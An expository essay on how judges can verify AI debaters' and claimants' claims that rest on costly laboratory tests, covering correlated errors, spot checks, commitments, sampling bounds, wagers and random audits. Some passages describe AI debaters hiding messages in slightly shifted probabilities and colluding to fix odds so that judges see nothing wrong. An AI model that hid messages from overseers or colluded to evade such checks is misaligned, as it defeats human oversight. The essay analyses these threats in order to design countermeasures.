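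*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, describes the same problem for evidence in general. A hidden flaw can occasionally make every piece of evidence wrong together without changing the error rate of any single piece, so checking pieces one at a time can't reveal it. The post's author is new to the field and asked for the argument to be checked, but its central formula is standard in survey statistics. If the errors in any two runs have correlation c, then n runs are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, this number stays below 100 however many runs there are, so the 19.9 million repeats in the written protocol would give the judge less information than 100 independent runs.

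A judge can make errors less correlated by sending repeats to different laboratories, with different batches of cells and reagents. A different kind of assay that bears on the same question is better still, since two methods are less likely to fail for the same reason. UK AISI makes the same distinction for human judges in a post on systematic error, which explains that more sampling reduces random noise, but if people are consistently wrong about a question, the procedure has to use different questions.

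Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the oracle is wrong on some queries. They suggest two versions of the problem, one in which a limited number of errors can fall anywhere and one in which the errors fall on a random subset of queries. The first is more worrying for a laboratory, because a dishonest developer may know which assays give false positives. For example, some compounds glow and can cause false positives in an assay that measures light. If 17 of the 66 claimed positives are false but always come out positive, repeating the assays won't expose them, and they help a dishonest developer as much as 17 assays that nobody can run.

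UK AISI proposes a rule for cases where nobody knows which of the oracle's answers are wrong. Before the debate, the parties assume that the oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. The opponent may then choose any set of questions within that limit and change the oracle's answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win exactly when its argument would survive any such set of errors.

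For the 99 assays with ε at 10%, the opponent can rewrite nine results, so the defender needs at least 59 positives instead of 50. Deep arguments tolerate much less noise. In the three-level claim about a drug, with 66 of 99 items favourable at each level, the opponent can overturn the claim by reversing 0.5% of the measurements, so the defender would lose even with ε at 1%. If all 99 items were favourable at every level, the opponent would need to reverse 125,000 measurements, or about 13%.

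Someone still has to estimate ε. A commenter on the post objected that many questions have no known true answers to compare with the human ones. Someone suggested in reply putting much more effort into a sample of questions and seeing how often the usual answer was wrong. Estimating ε is easier for laboratories, since they can run an assay on compounds whose properties are already well established.

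But the error rate on those compounds may not apply to the ones in a debate. UK AISI warns that trained debaters could concentrate on strange questions that people rarely meet, and that people could get most of these wrong even if their overall error rate is low. A developer could do the same by submitting a compound unlike any of the laboratory's controls.

### Inside the judge's tolerance

Even when a test has no systematic error, a judge who estimates probabilities from a limited number of runs has to tolerate small differences, or honest debaters would lose through bad luck. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can use this tolerance for its own purposes without giving up its chance of winning.

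In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody asked about. In the stochastic protocol, it can raise every stated probability by a small amount Δ to suggest one thing, or lower every probability by Δ to suggest the other, which leaves a faint signal in the simulated results.

Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest opponent will almost never have grounds to stop the debate. The debater wins about as often as the agreed procedure would say yes, give or take 1.3 percentage points. Meanwhile, the information that leaks through the results grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until the hidden message is largely out. (Their discussion says ΔT, but the theorem and its proof have Δ².)

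With the written protocol's constants, this effect accumulates slowly. For K = 1, Δ has to stay below 1/2400, or about 0.04 percentage points, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. But those constants also require 19.9 million repeats per dispute. A judge who can run only a realistic number of repeats has to tolerate much larger differences.

Suppose the judge can detect only misstatements of at least ten percentage points, and the debater shifts its probabilities up or down by five to encode a message. If the work includes 400 results that are each positive half the time, the shift changes the expected number of positives from 200 to either 220 or 180. The actual number typically varies by about 10, so someone who knew the code could read the message correctly about 98% of the time. The conclusion needs only 100 positives, so it would be safe either way.

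A judge who didn't know the code would probably notice nothing. Holland and colleagues measure the information in what the judge sees, whether or not the judge understands it. Their result is therefore more convincing as a warning about hidden messages between AI systems than as evidence that a debater could change a human judge's mind.

A debater can sometimes send such a message without misstating anything. Suppose the task is to name any compound in a library that binds to a protein. If several compounds from each of two chemical families bind, the debater can signal one thing by naming a compound from the first family and another by naming one from the second. The judge can test the named compound as often as they like and will always find that it binds.

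For shifted probabilities, Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent claim that the last W stated probabilities lean in the same direction, as an alternative to disputing a single one. The judge then repeats all W tests and adds up the differences. Random errors partly cancel in the sum but a steady lean doesn't, so the judge can detect a shift of 1/(d√W). A debater with a shift at least that large wins with probability at most 1/150, while an honest debater defending a true answer still wins with probability at least 3/5.

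This requires the judge to run many more tests. To catch shifts as small as 1/(16d), W has to be 256. For K = 1, the protocol as written then requires about 11 billion runs, more than 500 times as many as for a dispute over one result. The check also detects only a consistent bias in one direction. If a debater raised half of its probabilities and lowered the other half, in a pattern known to the message's intended reader, the sum would stay close to zero.

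## Spot checks and fresh samples without an opposing debater

Most of the protocols so far need an opponent who knows at least as much as the defender, and often there won't be one. A developer may be the only party that has run the assays, and no other AI system matches the most capable one. Without such an opponent, the judge has to decide alone what to test.

### Why ordinary proofs stop at a black box

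Cross-examination works when a calculation consults a black box, but interactive proofs don't. Interactive proofs are the classical methods for checking a calculation by questioning only the party that did it, and they start by turning the calculation into arithmetic. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, "A and B" becomes A × B, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. The resulting formula agrees with the original calculation when A and B are 0 or 1, but the judge can also evaluate it at other numbers, such as 5. If the claimant misstates a step, its formula differs from the right one. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few numbers, just as two different straight lines cross at most once, so a question about a random number exposes the misstatement almost every time.

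An assay has no such formula. A laboratory can test compound 4 and compound 5, but no compound corresponds to 4.7. The judge can therefore ask only the original questions, and a lie about one of them leaves the answers to the others unchanged.

A proof method relativizes if it still works when the computation can consult any black box. Debate relativizes, but interactive proofs with a single claimant generally don't. Without a black box, the two methods are equally powerful, since each can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory. Chen and colleagues say that researchers turned to debate because they were looking for methods that relativize. UK AISI holds that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes.

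### When the answer depends on every test

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove a limit on any method that relies on a single claimant. When the black box gives independent random answers, some calculations with t steps require the judge to make a number of queries proportional to t, so the claimant's help saves at most a constant factor.

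The idea behind the proof also works for the assays. Suppose every test is accurate and a claimant says that a drug passes all 99 assays. In one world the claim is true, and in another a single assay, chosen at random, is negative. The claimant in the second world can treat that result as positive and answer every question as an honest claimant would in the first. The judge can detect the difference only by running the negative assay, and the chance that m tests include it is m/99.

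The rest of the argument is the same as for Li and colleagues' lower bound. The judge needs 33 tests to be right at least two thirds of the time in both worlds, and 98 tests to be right 99% of the time.

Longer questioning doesn't help, because the dishonest claimant can always answer as the honest claimant would. Assuming that the claimant has limited computing power doesn't help either, since pretending that one result came out differently takes hardly any extra computation. But the argument, like Li and colleagues' bound, assumes that the results are unrelated.

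### Conclusions that survive some errors

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by limiting which conclusions the claimant may defend. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the test results never changes its answer. For such a computation, a claimant must falsify more than a fraction ε of the results to get a false conclusion accepted, so a random check finds a falsified result with probability greater than ε. About 1/ε checks give a reasonable chance of catching the claimant.

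Suppose that at least 50 of 99 assays must be positive and that the judge somehow knows the true number to be either at least 66 or at most 33. Changing 16 results can't change the verdict, so ε is 16/99, and a false claim needs at least 17 false entries in the table. Checking five randomly chosen assays from the table finds a false entry 61% of the time, and checking 25 finds one 99% of the time.

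The number of tests needed depends on ε, not on the size of the table. If ε is 10%, 44 tests give a 99% chance of catching a false conclusion, whether the conclusion rests on 99 results or a million.

However, robustness is an assumption about the real results, which the judge doesn't know. If the true number of positives is 49, the claimant needs only one false entry, and 25 random tests miss it 78% of the time. A judge who can read the whole table can instead use the margin in the claimed results, as Li and colleagues do with fractional block sensitivity. For a table with 66 positives, their method also needs only 16 tests instead of 25, because it skips the claimed negatives, where a false entry can't help the claimant.

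Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust. This protects a conclusion from occasional mistakes, but it doesn't make lies easier to find. Suppose a conclusion depends on all 20 experiments succeeding, and the claimant runs each one seven times and reports the majority result. The claimant can fake one experiment by falsifying four of its seven results. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those four, the judge has to repeat 95 of the 140 runs, chosen at random. A judge who trusts the tests would do better to run each of the 20 experiments once.

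### Fixing the record before the check

A spot check works only if the claimant commits to all its results before learning which ones the judge will check, so that it can't change them afterward. If the judge instead picks assay 37 and then asks for its result, the claimant can report that result truthfully, and can do the same for any other assay the judge picks.

For 99 assays, the claimant can give the judge the table of results. For a million results, it can use a Merkle tree, a standard tool in cryptography. The claimant computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each result, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until a single hash remains, which it sends to the judge. To reveal one result later, it sends that result along with the 20 or so hashes that connect it to the final hash. The judge uses these to recompute the final hash and checks that it matches the one received earlier.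 Changing a result without changing the final hash would take more computing power than any realistic claimant has.

The judge must also know, without reading the million results, that the conclusion follows from them. The claimant proves this with a cryptographic version of the interactive proofs described above. This works because the results are now fixed data, so this part of the argument no longer requires querying a black box. The spot checks separately test whether the data are true.

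Commitment matters even more when later tests depend on earlier ones. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 compounds, puts the best 100 through a second assay and the best 10 of those through a third. The judge can check a third-round result by repeating the assay, but also needs to know that the compound belonged in the third round, which depends on the earlier results. Without a commitment, the developer could invent a different set of earlier results to justify each compound the judge asks about. A commitment prevents this by requiring every answer to come from the same record.

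Chen and colleagues enforce this with either the Merkle tree or checksums, which are numbers calculated from the record at each stage. The checksum method works against a claimant with unlimited computing power. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Do later tests depend on earlier ones? | Claimant's computing power | Condition | Judge's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Unlimited | ε-robust | 1/ε |
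| Yes, in d stages | Unlimited | ε-robust | d/ε |
| Yes | Limited | ε-robust | 1/ε |
| Yes | Limited | Low-degree oracle | 1 |

Robustness is harder to achieve when tests come in stages. Chen and colleagues count only the falsified results, not the later ones that changed because of them. If the first test determines which of two series of experiments is run, and the two lead to opposite conclusions, falsifying that one result is enough to reverse the answer. The procedure is then not robust in any useful sense, however many experiments follow.

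### One query to a polynomial

The last row of the table looks ideal for a judge with a small budget because it requires only one query and no robustness. However, it applies only when the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula built from limited powers of its inputs.

The method makes the technique that fails for ordinary black boxes work again. The claimant commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions to the oracle and another that encodes the answers. The judge picks a random point, evaluates the first polynomial there to get a question, asks the oracle that question and compares the answer with the second polynomial. If the claimant lied about even one answer, the second polynomial is wrong almost everywhere, so the judge will almost certainly find a mismatch. The proof by Barbara and colleagues doesn't apply here because it needs two worlds that differ in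 very few answers, whereas two different low-degree polynomials differ at nearly every point.

The closest laboratory equivalent is probably a dose-response curve. If everyone knew that an effect rises in an exact straight line with the dose, a claimant who reported a different line would be wrong at every dose but one, and testing a random dose would expose the error. But real curves are only approximately simple, and measurements are noisy, so small lies could pass as measurement error. The assumption that the curve is simple is also empirical and would need its own tests.

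Chen and colleagues point out that a standard construction turns any database into a low-degree oracle, but the construction is much less useful for experiments. For a database with two entries, a and b, it draws the line that equals a at 0 and b at 1. The line's value at 5 is 5b − 4a, so calculating it requires both entries. With 99 assays, the value at a random point would normally depend on all 99 results, so the judge's one query would cost 99,000 dollars. The method suits a database that some trusted party already holds in full. Chen and colleagues describe it as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, and some experiments might be oracles of that kind.

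### Drawing fresh samples

Some claims describe a whole collection rather than a list of named results. A company might say how many different antibodies a blood sample contains, or that its library covers a region of chemistry evenly. The judge can check such claims by drawing random samples from the same source. The question is how much the claimant's help can reduce the number of samples needed.

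In *Verifying The Unseen*, Herman and Rothblum (2022) study a source that can produce up to N kinds of item. A judge working alone needs about N/log N samples to estimate how many kinds occur, how evenly they are spread, or how far they are from equally common. If the judge can question an untrusted claimant who knows the whole distribution, about √N samples are enough. For a million kinds, that is about 1,000 samples instead of 72,000, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors.

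A later paper by the same authors, *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024), extends this to any property that a computer could efficiently check from a full description of the source. The judge needs about √N/ρ² samples, where ρ is the inaccuracy they will tolerate. The extension assumes that the claimant can't break a standard kind of hash function, and an honest claimant has to collect about N samples. When N is huge, the judge needs far fewer samples than the claimant, but may still need many. With a million kinds and a tolerance of 10%, the formula gives 100,000 samples before constant factors.

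No protocol can do much better for these properties. Suppose the claim is that all N kinds are equally common. This describes the source completely, so the judge can work out alone anything an honest claimant could say, and needs about √N samples with or without the claimant's help. With far fewer, the judge will see too few repeats to tell whether kinds are missing. In 100 draws from a million equally common kinds, the chance of a repeat is about 0.5%, and if half the kinds are missing it is about 1%. In 5,000 draws, the judge can expect about 12 matching pairs if all the kinds are present and 25 if half are missing.

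The opposite claim, that the kinds are far from equally common, takes far fewer samples to verify. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) show in *Verification of Statistical Properties* that a claimant can prove it while the judge draws a number of samples that doesn't grow with N. They argue that buyers of data usually want to know this, because nobody pays for data that look like uniform noise.

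A judge can use a blind test to check a claimed difference with little work. Suppose a developer says that its treatment changes cells so much that it can tell treated from untreated cells 95% of the time. The judge prepares ten unlabelled vials, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to treat the cells, and asks the developer to sort them. If the judge allows one mistake, an honest developer passes 91% of the time. If the treatment does nothing, the developer can only guess and passes about 1% of the time. The developer does all the measuring, so the judge's only lab work is preparing the vials. There is no equally easy test of a claim that two preparations are identical, because a developer can fail to tell them apart even when they differ.

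### Verifying that no better rule exists

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) considers a claimant who has learned a rule for making predictions, such as which compounds are toxic. The judge can easily check the rule's error rate by trying it on a modest number of fresh cases. It is harder to know whether an error rate of, say, 15% is good, because the claimant might have found the best rule of its type or overlooked one that is nearly always right.

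A claimant can sometimes prove that no better rule exists by pointing to cases that conflict. Suppose the permitted rules all classify cases as toxic above a certain dose and differ only in the cut-off. The claimant says that 15% of cases are toxic at doses below 10 mg, and another 15% are harmless at doses above 20 mg. Any cut-off up to 20 mg gets the second group wrong, and any higher cut-off gets the first group wrong. So every rule is wrong on at least 15% of cases, and the judge can check the sizes of the two groups with a few random cases.

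Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules with d separate cut-offs. Learning such a rule takes about d samples, while checking that a proposed rule's error is at most about twice the lowest possible takes about √d. Learning a rule to that weaker standard without help still takes about d samples, so the weaker standard doesn't explain the saving.

For other types of rule, the claimant's help saves the judge almost no samples. Goldwasser and colleagues construct such a class from randomly chosen rules that each label exactly half of all possible items as negative. If every item is actually positive, the best rule is the one whose "negative" half contains the rarest items. To verify that a rule is the best, the judge has to learn which items are rare, which takes about d samples, as many as learning the rule from scratch. This is true however much data the claimant has.

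| What the judge wants to establish | Samples without help | Samples with a claimant's help |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds, or how evenly they are spread | N/log N | √N |
| All N kinds are equally common | √N | √N |
| The kinds are far from equally common | N/log N | Constant |
| A rule with d cut-offs is close to the best | d | √d |
| A rule from the random class is close to the best | d | d |

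(The table again leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors.)

A more practical method applies when examples, such as compounds, are cheap to collect but expensive to test. The judge tests a few compounds, hides them in a long list of untested ones and asks the claimant for all the results. If the claimant gets any of the tested compounds wrong, the judge rejects everything. Otherwise the judge uses the claimant's results to learn a rule. The judge has to test 148 compounds to come within ten percentage points of the best possible error rate with 95% confidence, however complicated the rule is, while the full list may contain many thousands.

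This is a spot check in reverse order. The judge runs the tests before asking, so the claimant doesn't need to commit to anything. But an honest claimant would lose if just one of the 148 measurements were unlucky.

Goldwasser and colleagues hope that methods like these could make some scientific studies cheaper to verify than to repeat. They think the best candidates are claims that there is no better explanation for the data, such as a finding that no genetic variant on a certain chromosome is linked to a disease. These methods assume that the judge can sample from the population the claim is about. A developer who chooses which patients or compounds the judge can reach also has some control over the samples.

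### Checks that somebody carries out wrongly

A passed check can be misleading for two reasons. The judge may have checked something that happened to be true, or may have carried out the check badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September 2026, gives each its own number. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the judge carries out correctly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the judge does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

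1 − c(1 − q).

The judge starts with a score of 1 and divides it by this number after every pass. The judge rejects the claim after any failure and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. If the claim is false, the average score never rises above 1, counting a failure as 0, because each pass multiplies the score by at most 1 divided by the probability of passing. If δ is 1%, for example, the score must reach 100, and a score that averages at most 1 can do that at most 1% of the time. This bound holds even if the judge chooses each check after seeing the earlier answers.

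For the table with 66 claimed positives, a random check of one positive gives q = 49/66. If the laboratory carries out every test correctly, the judge needs 16 passes to reach a score of 100. If it does so only 90% of the time, the formula gives 0.768 and the judge needs 18 passes.

Two extra tests seem a small burden, but the effect on honest claimants is much worse. In the worst case, every botched test counts as a failure, and an honest claimant passes all 18 tests only 15% of the time. To accept a true claim 95% of the time, the laboratory would have to get each test right about 99.7% of the time. These worst-case assumptions are pessimistic because the same kind of error won't normally help liars and hurt honest claimants every time. A laboratory that knows how its tests go wrong can do better, for instance by repeating only the failures.

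A judge may want to test a result that looks suspicious, but a claimant could have made true results look suspicious on purpose. The guarantee still holds if the judge tosses a coin before each test and tests a suspicious result on heads and a random positive on tails. Only the random picks have a known chance of finding a lie, so by the same score the judge needs 34 passes instead of 16 when tests are accurate.

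There is little evidence from practice. The same paper reports simulations, without human participants, in which one language model questioned another about difficult exam questions. Answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### What an opponent adds

An opponent who knows the truth can tell the judge which test to run. For the drug that must pass all 99 assays, this cuts the number of tests from 98 to one.

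An opponent also reduces the number of fresh samples the judge needs. If a million kinds of item are far from equally common, some group of them must turn up much more often than its size would suggest. An opponent who knows the distribution can name that group. Suppose the opponent says that a certain half of the kinds makes up 75% of all draws, while the claimant says 50%. The judge can tell who is right from about 80 fresh samples, with roughly a 1% chance of error either way. With only the claimant, the judge would need thousands of samples.

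Canetti and colleagues find an even larger gap when the judge must choose between two prediction models that are nearly equally good. The models may differ on only a few proteins among an astronomical number, and random samples would almost never include one. With two competing parties, the judge can find these proteins by repeated halving, as in the prime-counting debate, and then needs one experiment. To choose as precisely with only one party's help, the judge would have to know the true answer for almost every protein.

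Adding more claimants doesn't help by itself. Canonne and colleagues show that if all the claimants might be lying, a judge still needs about √N samples to verify that all N kinds are equally common, even when several claimants know the distribution. Debate needs fewer samples only because it assumes one side is honest.

The opponent must also know which result is false, because the judge can pick results to test at random without help. Random picks may be enough if the conclusion would still hold with a few results wrong. But when the conclusion depends on every result, the judge has to test nearly all of them unless somebody who knows where the error is points it out. Without an opponent, only the claimant could do that, and it would need a reason to point out its own doubtful results, such as a randomly audited bet on each of them.

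## Amplification, wagers and random audits

In amplification, the copies of the model that answer subquestions face no opponent and lose nothing if they are wrong. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because nobody has to manage the incentives of copies that are trained only to solve the problem they are given. But someone still has to check the copies' answers against the physical world.

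### Where tests enter amplification

In the five toy problems, some kinds of subquestion are answered correctly and immediately without going through the model. Christiano and colleagues call these primitive questions. For example, when the problem is to find the distance between two points in a network, the algorithm standing in for the person can ask whether two points have a direct link. The algorithm never sees the whole network, so it can get facts about it directly only by asking primitive questions. In a laboratory, the primitive questions would be leaf claims, and the true answers would come from tests.

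In the toy problems Christiano and colleagues used, looking up an answer cost nothing. They called the splitting algorithm between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem, trained a second model to imitate it, and used that model to produce the training examples. Each example could need several lookups. At $1,000 per lookup, even 6,000 lookups would cost $6 million.

Testing every leaf claim behind one hard question could cost far more. If each question splits into q others and the splitting goes d levels deep, there are q^d leaf claims. With q = 10 and d = 6, there are a million leaf claims, and the assays to test them would cost a billion dollars.

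Amplification never unfolds the whole tree, because the model answers the first set of subquestions from what it has learned so far. The same shortcut can save tests. The model predicts most of the results, and the judge runs real tests on a sample of them, both to train the predictor and to check it. (This is an extension of the scheme. Christiano and colleagues don't discuss primitive answers that cost money.)

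The model in the toy problems could read the entire network, so it could answer a primitive question by finding the link. But before an assay is run, a laboratory predictor has to infer the outcome from results for other compounds, and current models do this only moderately well.

### What a sample of real tests secures

The judge should choose which predictions to test only after the model has made them. Christiano's essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, on Arbital, describes the same rule for human labels. If the system can't predict which cases people will check, there can't be any noticeable difference between those cases and the rest, so a system that does well on the checked cases must also do well on the unchecked ones.

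If the tests are accurate, the required sample size is easy to calculate. If 300 randomly chosen predictions all turn out right, the judge can be 95% confident that the predictor is wrong less than 1% of the time on questions of that kind. The judge with 5,000 dollars can run five tests. If all five predictions are right, the judge can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 45%.

Either way, the figure is an average. Suppose 1% of the leaf claims concern heart damage, and the predictor gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Its error rate is only 1%, but it is useless for deciding whether a drug is safe. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the general point that training for good average performance can fail to control rare but very harmful events.

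*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes random audits of companies that run language models for customers. Its formula shows that random audits can detect frequent cheating but need far more samples to find rare errors. If a company cheats on 10% of requests and an audit recognises only 1% of the cheating, about 3,000 audits have a 95% chance of exposing the company, however many requests it handles. But if a predictor is wrong about only one leaf claim in 100,000, the formula gives 300,000 audits for the same chance of finding an error, even with perfect tests. A sample of 300 claims would have about a 0.3% chance of including a wrong one.

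A judge who knows which claims are decisive can test them more often than their share of the tree would suggest, or every time. That doesn't help when nobody has recognised a claim as decisive, and it doesn't help much when the decisive test is of a new kind, because the predictor has had no similar results to learn from. Christiano and colleagues say the training questions have to cover every subquestion that comes up along the way, and leave it to the system's designer to ensure that they do.

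### Faults that nobody is looking for

Accurate predictions can also combine into a wrong conclusion. Suppose a drug has to pass 50 assays, exactly one of them will fail, and nobody can tell which. A predictor that answers "pass" every time is right about 98% of the assays, but its answers imply that the drug will pass. Giving each assay a 98% chance of passing doesn't solve the problem, because a person who multiplies the 50 chances together will give the drug a 36% chance of passing when it is certain to fail.

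This is the obfuscated arguments problem again. No opponent objects that the conclusion looks wrong, so the model trains on the wrong answer and later questions build on it. This can happen without malice if a person makes an unlucky choice about how to split the question. Christiano and colleagues expect to let the model make that choice too once it is good enough.

Ordinary errors also build up. In the toy problems, the team was slightly less accurate at each level than the model was one level down, because the team needs several right answers at once.

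Some checks fit inside the decomposition. In the network problem, the algorithm queries the first step of a route, looks up whether that link exists, and returns a question mark if it doesn't. This catches an answer that contradicts a fact the person thought to check. Randomly checking one of the 50 assays will find nothing wrong 98% of the time. The judge might do better to spend the money one level up, on a study of the whole drug, if they can afford one.

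### Betting on a judgment that may never happen

People will look for faults if they can make money by finding them. *Of arguments and wagers* (Christiano, 2020; first written in 2014) describes two parties who disagree and a judge who could settle the matter only by spending a long time on it. The judge asks them to bet on what the judge would conclude. If one of them won't bet, the judge can declare the case settled without hearing it.

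Suppose each party is willing to risk 200 dollars to win 100, because each thinks it has at least a two-thirds chance of winning, though they can't both be right. The judge takes both bets, hears the arguments, collects 200 dollars from the loser and pays 100 to the winner. The remaining 100 dollars pay for the judge's time, whoever wins.

The judge keeps raising the stakes until either the parties will bet at nearly the same odds, in which case the judge adopts those odds without hearing the case, or the gap between their odds is large enough at those stakes to pay for a hearing. The stakes must be high because a party might willingly lose ten cents to influence the judge.

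The parties can bet on any claim in the argument, and on the claims that support it. Christiano's example is a dispute about the number of trees in North America. As in the prime-counting debate, the parties keep splitting the total, first by country and then by region, until they disagree only about the trees on a particular hill, which somebody can go and count.

Christiano also suggests replacing dollars with "attention points", each worth perhaps a minute of the judge's time. A party that runs out of points can't make more claims. He says that with N similar claims, no stake should exceed about 1/√N of the whole pool, so that luck doesn't decide the outcome.

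### Letting a disagreement pay for the assay

Christiano's bets are about what a judge will believe after hearing arguments. The version that follows adapts them to experiments by having the parties bet on the result of a test.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether assay 37 will be positive, and each is at least two-thirds sure of being right. Each stakes 2,000 dollars to win 1,000. The judge runs the assay, collects 2,000 dollars from the loser and pays the winner 1,000. The remaining 1,000 covers the price of the assay, so the test costs the judge nothing. If the debaters were each only 51% sure, each would have to stake 25,500 dollars to cover the same assay, so small disagreements probably wouldn't lead to a test.

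Betting on results makes disputes easier to settle. Overcoming Bias' *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets* compares bets on one specific experiment with bets on abstract questions, such as whether grapes cure cancer, and finds that the specific ones protect bettors best against a corrupt judge. However, the odds on an experiment give the probability of a positive result, not the probability that the compound binds. Debaters who are certain that a compound binds would still put the chance of a positive result at 90% if the assay misses binding one time in ten.

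There is some evidence that people can bet well on experiments. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) reports on a project that repeated 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science*. A prediction market held beforehand was very good at identifying which studies would replicate. But the traders knew that all 21 would be tested, whereas the wagers here are meant to get honest odds when most experiments won't be run.

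Attention points are harder to apply to physical experiments. With 99 assays to bet on, Christiano's rule limits each stake to about a tenth of the pool. The loser's stake has to cover the price of an assay, so the pool has to be worth at least ten assays, but the judge has money for only five.

The debaters also have a reason to settle privately. If each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, both get poor odds from the judge, and Christiano points out that they could gain by doing more research or consulting an expert first. For a laboratory dispute, they might share the cost of a cheap pilot test. This saves the judge money, but the judge may then see only the agreed odds and have no way to tell whether they are honest.

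### Testing one claim in fifty

Random tests create an expected penalty for dishonest claims even when nobody bets against them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) notes that when checks are partial and noisy, the incentive to be truthful depends on both how the judge allocates the checks and how the judge scores the answers.

Suppose the judge tests one claim in 50, chosen at random after the claims are fixed. The test rejects 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. The claimant scores 1 if the judge accepts the claim, either untested or after it passes. The claimant scores 0 for conceding and −L for failing a test.

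A false claim then fails with probability 0.9/50, or 1.8%. Making it is worth, on average,

0.982 − 0.018 × L,

which is negative once L exceeds about 55. A true claim fails with probability 0.1/50, or 0.2%, and is worth

0.998 − 0.002 × L,

which stays positive as long as L is below 499. Any penalty between 55 and 499 therefore makes false claims unprofitable and true ones worthwhile. At 1,000 dollars a test, the judge spends an average of 20 dollars per claim.

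*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for AI agents that submit proposals to an auditor, and adds the cost of preparing a proposal. (The published inequality swaps two of the costs, as the paper's payoff formulas show.) Inventing a result costs less than measuring one, so the penalty must also offset this difference. If honest reporting costs the claimant an extra 0.2, the smallest penalty that works rises from 55 to about 66.

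The example also assumes that the claimant knows whether its claim is true, but it doesn't know this when nobody has run the experiment. An unsure claimant weighs the penalty against its own estimate of the chance of failing. The table shows how confident it must be for the claim to be worth making.

| Penalty L | Claim pays if the claimant's confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 55 | about 1% |
| 99 | 50% |
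| 166 | 75% |
| 277 | 90% |
| 499 | never pays |

A penalty of 60 would stop outright lies, but a claimant would still make a claim it thought had a 15% chance of being true. A judge who wants claims to be at least 90% likely to be true needs a penalty of about 277. At that level, an honest claimant loses more than half the value of each true claim to expected penalties.

The audits do not make the protocol sound. If a claimant makes a false claim despite the penalty, through recklessness or miscalculation, the judge accepts it 98.2% of the time. The audits work by making false claims not worth the risk, so they protect the judge only from claimants who respond to the penalty.

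### When no penalty works

If the judge tests a fraction a of claims, and a claim fails its test with probability f, making the claim pays as long as

L < 1/(a × f) − 1.

The usable penalties lie between the value of this formula for false claims and its value for true ones. The two values converge as the test gets worse at distinguishing false claims from true ones. If false claims fail 60% of the time and true ones 50%, the range shrinks from 55–499 to 82–99. If both fail equally often, any penalty that deters false claims also deters true ones, however frequent the testing. Repeating the chosen assay widens the range if the errors are independent. For an assay with a 10% error rate, the majority result of seven runs is wrong 0.27% of the time, which gives a range of 49 to about 18,500.

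The judge also has to be able to collect the penalty. If acceptance is worth a million dollars to a developer, a penalty of 55 times that value is 55 million dollars for failing a single test, and a small company would go bankrupt before paying it. If a claimant can lose at most 20 times what it stands to gain, the judge has to test about one claim in 19 instead of one in 50. With a limit of five times the gain, the judge has to test nearly one in five. If the claimant loses only the acceptance itself, false claims are profitable even when the judge tests every one of them, because a tenth of them pass.

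An AI system in training can't go bankrupt, since the penalty is only a number in its reward. But a penalty of 277 applied to one in 500 true claims would probably make the training signal very noisy.

### Cautious and colluding bettors

Even claimants who could pay may not want to take the risk. For example, an honest claimant with total wealth of 300 might dislike losing half of it as much as they would like doubling it. With L at 277, making a true claim is worth 0.44 on average, but this claimant would still concede because one unlucky test would take nearly all their wealth. A richer competitor with a true claim would go ahead, so the judge would hear mostly from the rich.

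A commenter raised the same objection to Christiano's wagers, that the odds would depend on which party could better tolerate risk. Christiano replied that the scheme works if somebody on each side will risk as much as the judge's time is worth. If the people who hold a view won't collectively risk that much, he thinks the judge is basically stuck, unless the judge provides the stakes by giving each party a budget of minutes. A laboratory version would hand out credits for tests, which brings back the problem of the small pool. Another commenter wouldn't offer even 80 to 1 on a claim they were 99% sure of, because someone's willingness to take the other side would suggest a mistake.

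Collusion is harder to deal with. If both debaters want the judge to believe that a compound works, they can agree on false odds, leaving no gap between their odds to pay for a test. When a commenter raised this worry, Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth. He conceded that when there are more possible answers than experts, it is less likely that an expert will happen to favour the right one, and the judge is relying on some experts wanting to argue for the truth because it is the truth. Another of his essays, *Delegating to a mixed crowd* on Arbital, applies the wagers to ten AI programs of which only one or two may be helpful. Any program can challenge another's proposal and win points if the challenge succeeds. He guesses that this would work if the arguments worked, but calls collusion a significant concern when every program cares only about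 its own points.

The judge can test some claims at random even when the bettors agree. Two colluding debaters then face the same calculation as a single claimant, with their gains and losses combined. Random tests also catch mistakes that honest debaters share, which wagers alone can't do.

Without tests, the judge could reward parties for agreeing with one another. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* mentions peer prediction methods, which reward reports that match or help predict other people's reports. But colluding parties would earn the reward, and so would AI agents that share a misconception.

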